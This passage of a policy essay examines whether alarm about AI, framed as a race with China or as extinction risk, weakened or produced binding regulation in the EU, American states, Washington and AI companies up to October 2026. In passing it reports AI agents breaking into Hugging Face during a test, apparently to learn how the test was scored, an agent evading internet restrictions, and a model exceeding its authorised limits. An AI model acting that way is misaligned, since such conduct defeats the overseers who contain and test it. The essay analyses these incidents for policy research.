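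Abiri's evidence is mostly quotations. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to regulate as Europe does. Such quotations show that politicians and companies use the race with China to argue against rules, but not that the argument changed anyone's vote. Companies also made this argument before the current alarm. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing in 2018 warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. If firms will always find some reason to oppose regulation, the race may only be the latest reason.

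Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, though he admits the evidence there is more circumstantial. In July 2023 the government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI, and Reuters reported that officials wanted to support the industry. But the government kept mandatory security assessments, registration of algorithms and strict controls on content. The Chinese government therefore talked about a race while still regulating more tightly than the United States did.

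### The extinction frame

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many of them speculative. The papers often compared machines with people, calculated probabilities on a weak basis, and ignored who owns the technology and what infrastructure it needs. The reviewers conclude that policymakers should stop prioritizing existential risk scenarios and focus on how companies and governments use AI now.

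Their review is evidence about the quality of those papers, but it does not measure how the warnings affected regulation. A badly argued paper may have no effect on a law about biased hiring, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no general loss of concern about such harms. Bareis and colleagues also say that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into American policy. That is hard to reconcile with Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

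The best policy example for critics of emergency framing is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Opponents said the bill directed legislators towards hypothetical dangers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill supports the opposing view equally well, because it would probably not have existed without warnings of catastrophe, and a weaker version later became law.

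The warnings also reached governments that had said little about extreme risks. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. The British government held its AI safety summit that November and set up an institute to test advanced models. Some of this attention was due to ChatGPT, but governments probably would not have chosen to test for biological weapons and loss of control if nobody had warned of them.

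### Preparing for an AI emergency

Planning for emergencies can require permanent institutions. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked whether the American government could detect and respond to three events: an AI system escaping human control, foreign agents stealing a powerful model, and users getting around a model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. They wrote a scenario for each and looked for gaps in the government's preparedness. In the first, a company under competitive pressure lets an AI system do much of its research. Employees see the danger but do not know whom in government to contact.

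Several of the ten recommendations from Wasil and colleagues would suit the regulator in the opening example. They want officials to interview laboratory staff regularly, inspectors to work inside the companies, and agencies to rehearse their responses. An inspector who is there every day could notice a failing safeguard before anything escapes, and would already know the company if something did. Wasil and colleagues present their recommendations as a complement to other regulation, but a government with a small budget might still choose the hotline and leave out the inspectors.

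In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) goes further towards a standing rule. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt, and the company would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then investigate and require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards. Ortega takes these powers from American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

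His proposal applies only to publicly released models, although he notes that companies could also write such cases for internal use. A reporting duty that started at public release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, which happened during a test, or the September incident that year, which happened during training.

### The same words in three jurisdictions

If alarm about AI spreads around the world, governments might be expected to adopt similar rules. In January 2026 Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, to find out why they had not. A program moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared together. For two terms x and y, the researchers calculated

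NPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

where p(x) is the share of windows containing x and p(x, y) the share containing both. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. They also built networks of linked terms. "Degree centrality" measures how many other terms a term is linked to, and "eigenvector centrality" gives extra weight to links with terms that are themselves central.

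| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | High-risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety and security) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
| Closest to "safety" (NPMI) | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU certifies AI as a product, the United States manages it as a technical system whose risks vary by sector, and China supervises it as part of the infrastructure of social order.

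The American result rests on very little text. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 of the American windows, which suggests that it occurs only once in the processed text, because a single occurrence falls into 15 successive 15-word windows. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, because "health" appears in 975 windows. The American documents include Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

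The study doesn't test displacement. It combines three years of documents, so it cannot show whether a government's language changed after an alarm. The researchers also warn that what officials write may differ from what they enforce. The study suggests that governments respond to alarm by using procedures they already have. In Europe and China, these include certification and registration, which are slow and permanent. A government without a suitable procedure may be more likely to improvise.

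### How near the danger was

The evidence that AI was an imminent danger changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. In the spring of 2023, it consisted mainly of expert judgement and the surprising abilities of GPT-4. No AI system had caused anything like a catastrophe or been shown to be capable of one. The evidence was enough to justify research and the drafting of rules, but it gave little support to any particular date for a catastrophe.

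Amodei told the Senate that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026, Wasil and colleagues report. No such attack is publicly known as of early October 2026, but he was forecasting what AI would make possible. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. His forecast therefore looks early or partly right.

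As of March 2025, Ortega thought that publicly available models did not yet appear to pose much danger, but noted that OpenAI's ratings of its own models had risen from low to medium risk in several areas within months. This trend was more worrying than the models themselves, and it supported building a regulator quickly. It gave much less support to OpenAI's claim that state laws endangered the nation, because that claim depended on a forecast about China.

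The evidence about cyberattacks became strong in the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face break-in was one piece of it. Another came on 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 1 September OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. People who called for urgent action against AI-run hacking that autumn were describing something that had already happened.

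These incidents show that leading companies failed to contain their own systems, which anyone worried about loss of control would count as a bad sign. They are weaker evidence that extinction is near. METR found that the agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. People still disagree about whether a more capable system would go from such behaviour to taking power.

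### The record up to October 2026

The table separates fast or voluntary responses from standing rules.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast or voluntary** | | | |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Announced 18 August 2026 | None | Safeguards, after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training and outside cyber tests | Announced 31 August 2026 | None | Better alignment and security |
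| OpenAI pauses most work with its top models that involves tools | By 25 September 2026 | None | An agent had evaded internet restrictions |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September 2026 | Apparently none | Checks on what models can do, especially cyberattacks |
| Federal "Super Intelligence Force" | Announced 4 October 2026 | Executive body with no stated regulatory powers | American leadership; risks and opportunities of AI |
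| **Standing rules** | | | |
| EU power to enforce rules for general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | Binding, with fines | Safety, fundamental rights and systemic risk |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding from those dates | Technical standards not ready; simpler rules |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | In force 1 January 2026 | Binding | Discrimination |
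| California's SB 53 | In force 1 January 2026 | Binding, with fines | Catastrophic risk and transparency |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force 1 January 2027 | Binding, with fines | Severe harm from advanced models |

Legislators passed every standing law in the table before the July attack, and every fast response came after it. This alone is weak evidence for displacement, because three months is too short to write a statute. A better test is whether alarm weakened rules that already existed or were close to passing.

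### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of preventive rules being delayed. Most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to December 2027, and moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, so the alarm of 2026 cannot explain it. The bodies writing the technical standards were late, and without finished standards companies could not easily show that they complied. Industry also lobbied for more time, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission itself wanted simpler rules to make Europe more competitive. A mild version of the race frame therefore probably contributed, but the late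 standards would have caused problems even without it.

Negotiators had written most of the rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. These rules kept to their timetable, while the rules on hiring slipped. The simpler explanation is that companies could follow the general-purpose rules through a code of practice, which experts had finished in July 2025, without waiting for the missing standards. A critic could instead call this another kind of displacement, since the rules that went ahead were the ones closest to catastrophic risk. But the enforcement date had been in the law since 2024, so while alarm may have helped to put these rules into the law, it did not speed up their enforcement.

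From December 2026, the amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused an outcry the previous winter, and this visible, present harm probably led to the permanent rule within a year.

### The American states

California's SB 53 supports the rival claim better than anything else on the list, though it took time to pass. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because, he said, it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them. Large AI companies had also lobbied hard against it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

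SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report certain serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The employee protections fill one of the gaps in Wasil and colleagues' scenario. But the law does not require a licence, and it drops the liability rules that companies had opposed most. It seems to have resulted from alarm, though lobbying seems to have weakened it. Its definition of a reportable incident focuses largely on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count.

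New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and greatly reduced the maximum fines. As in California, industry pressure explains the weakening better than emergency framing does. The alarm did little to help or hinder the Illinois law, which legislators passed in 2024 to stop employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. It took effect on schedule.

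The race frame did threaten these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to beat China. The ban would have been displacement on a large scale, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but California's law still came into force a few weeks later. These events suggest that the race frame is more persuasive to the president than to senators, who have their own states' laws to defend.

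### Washington

The federal government has come closest to what critics of emergency framing describe. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and test results. The order mostly used the language of risk, but Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a national security statute from the Korean War. The order was quick to issue but easy to cancel, and Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day in office. His administration called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American leadership.

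Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI weakened prevention, and he justified it by citing the race with China. But the Republican platform had already promised the revocation in July 2024, in a passage that accused the order of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas and didn't mention China. A Republican president would probably have revoked the order without any talk of a race.

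The order also did not replace a statute that was about to pass. In 2024, prompted by warnings of extreme risk, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a possible licensing scheme for AI systems above a certain level of computing power, similar to the law in the opening example. Congress never passed it, just as it has failed to pass most major technology bills in recent decades.

The accord of 29 September 2026 looks more like a substitute for law. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. Signing was voluntary, and Trump described the accord as the industry regulating itself. He had also ruled out federal regulation, although some industry leaders had recently asked for it.

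On 9 September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules, eighteen months after proposing a voluntary partnership. The summer's incidents are the obvious reason for the change, and if they were the cause, alarm moved a powerful company towards binding rules. But a national law might also override the state laws that OpenAI complained about in 2025, so its motives may have changed less than its position.

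On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

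A temporary group led by an intelligence chief who worries about coming second fits securitisation theory well. But the group may also work on more ordinary rules. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group's charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The group has 120 days to report to Trump. Clayton has cited financial regulation as a model, and financial regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission are permanent bodies with real powers.

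Two Democrats in Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, have questioned whether the group will produce lasting protection, and Trahan objects that it lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. They may be right, but the accord and the group probably didn't displace a statute, since Trump had opposed regulation throughout. The accord could still become placebo policy if Congress cites it as a reason to do nothing, which would support the critics' argument. But if the group recommends mandatory reporting and Congress adopts it, the fast response will have led to a standing rule.

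Framing AI as a race has not prevented talks with China either. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries have not agreed to any limits so far, and Sears's theory implies that rivalry will restrict what such talks can achieve.

### The companies

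In February 2026 Anthropic weakened one of the industry's few standing commitments, its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The revised policy no longer requires a pause when the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The change is an example of Abiri's logic within a company. Nobody had declared an emergency, and ordinary commercial competition can explain it without any appeal to national security.

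After the summer's incidents, the companies paused some work, but each set its own terms and could resume at any time. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, once it was satisfied with its safeguards. The incident that led to the next pause came about three weeks later. In the model of fast and slow measures, these pauses are sensible emergency measures because they can reduce the danger within days. They also did not obviously use up anything a legislature needed. OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

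On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, and Musk said Amodei was right. Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

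The evaluators resemble the resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues had recommended two years earlier, so the alarm revived an existing proposal, as Kingdon would expect. But the companies have adopted the proposal without its legal powers. A resident inspector at an American nuclear plant works for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order the plant to shut down. An evaluator at an AI company has only the access the company has promised and cannot order it to stop anything.
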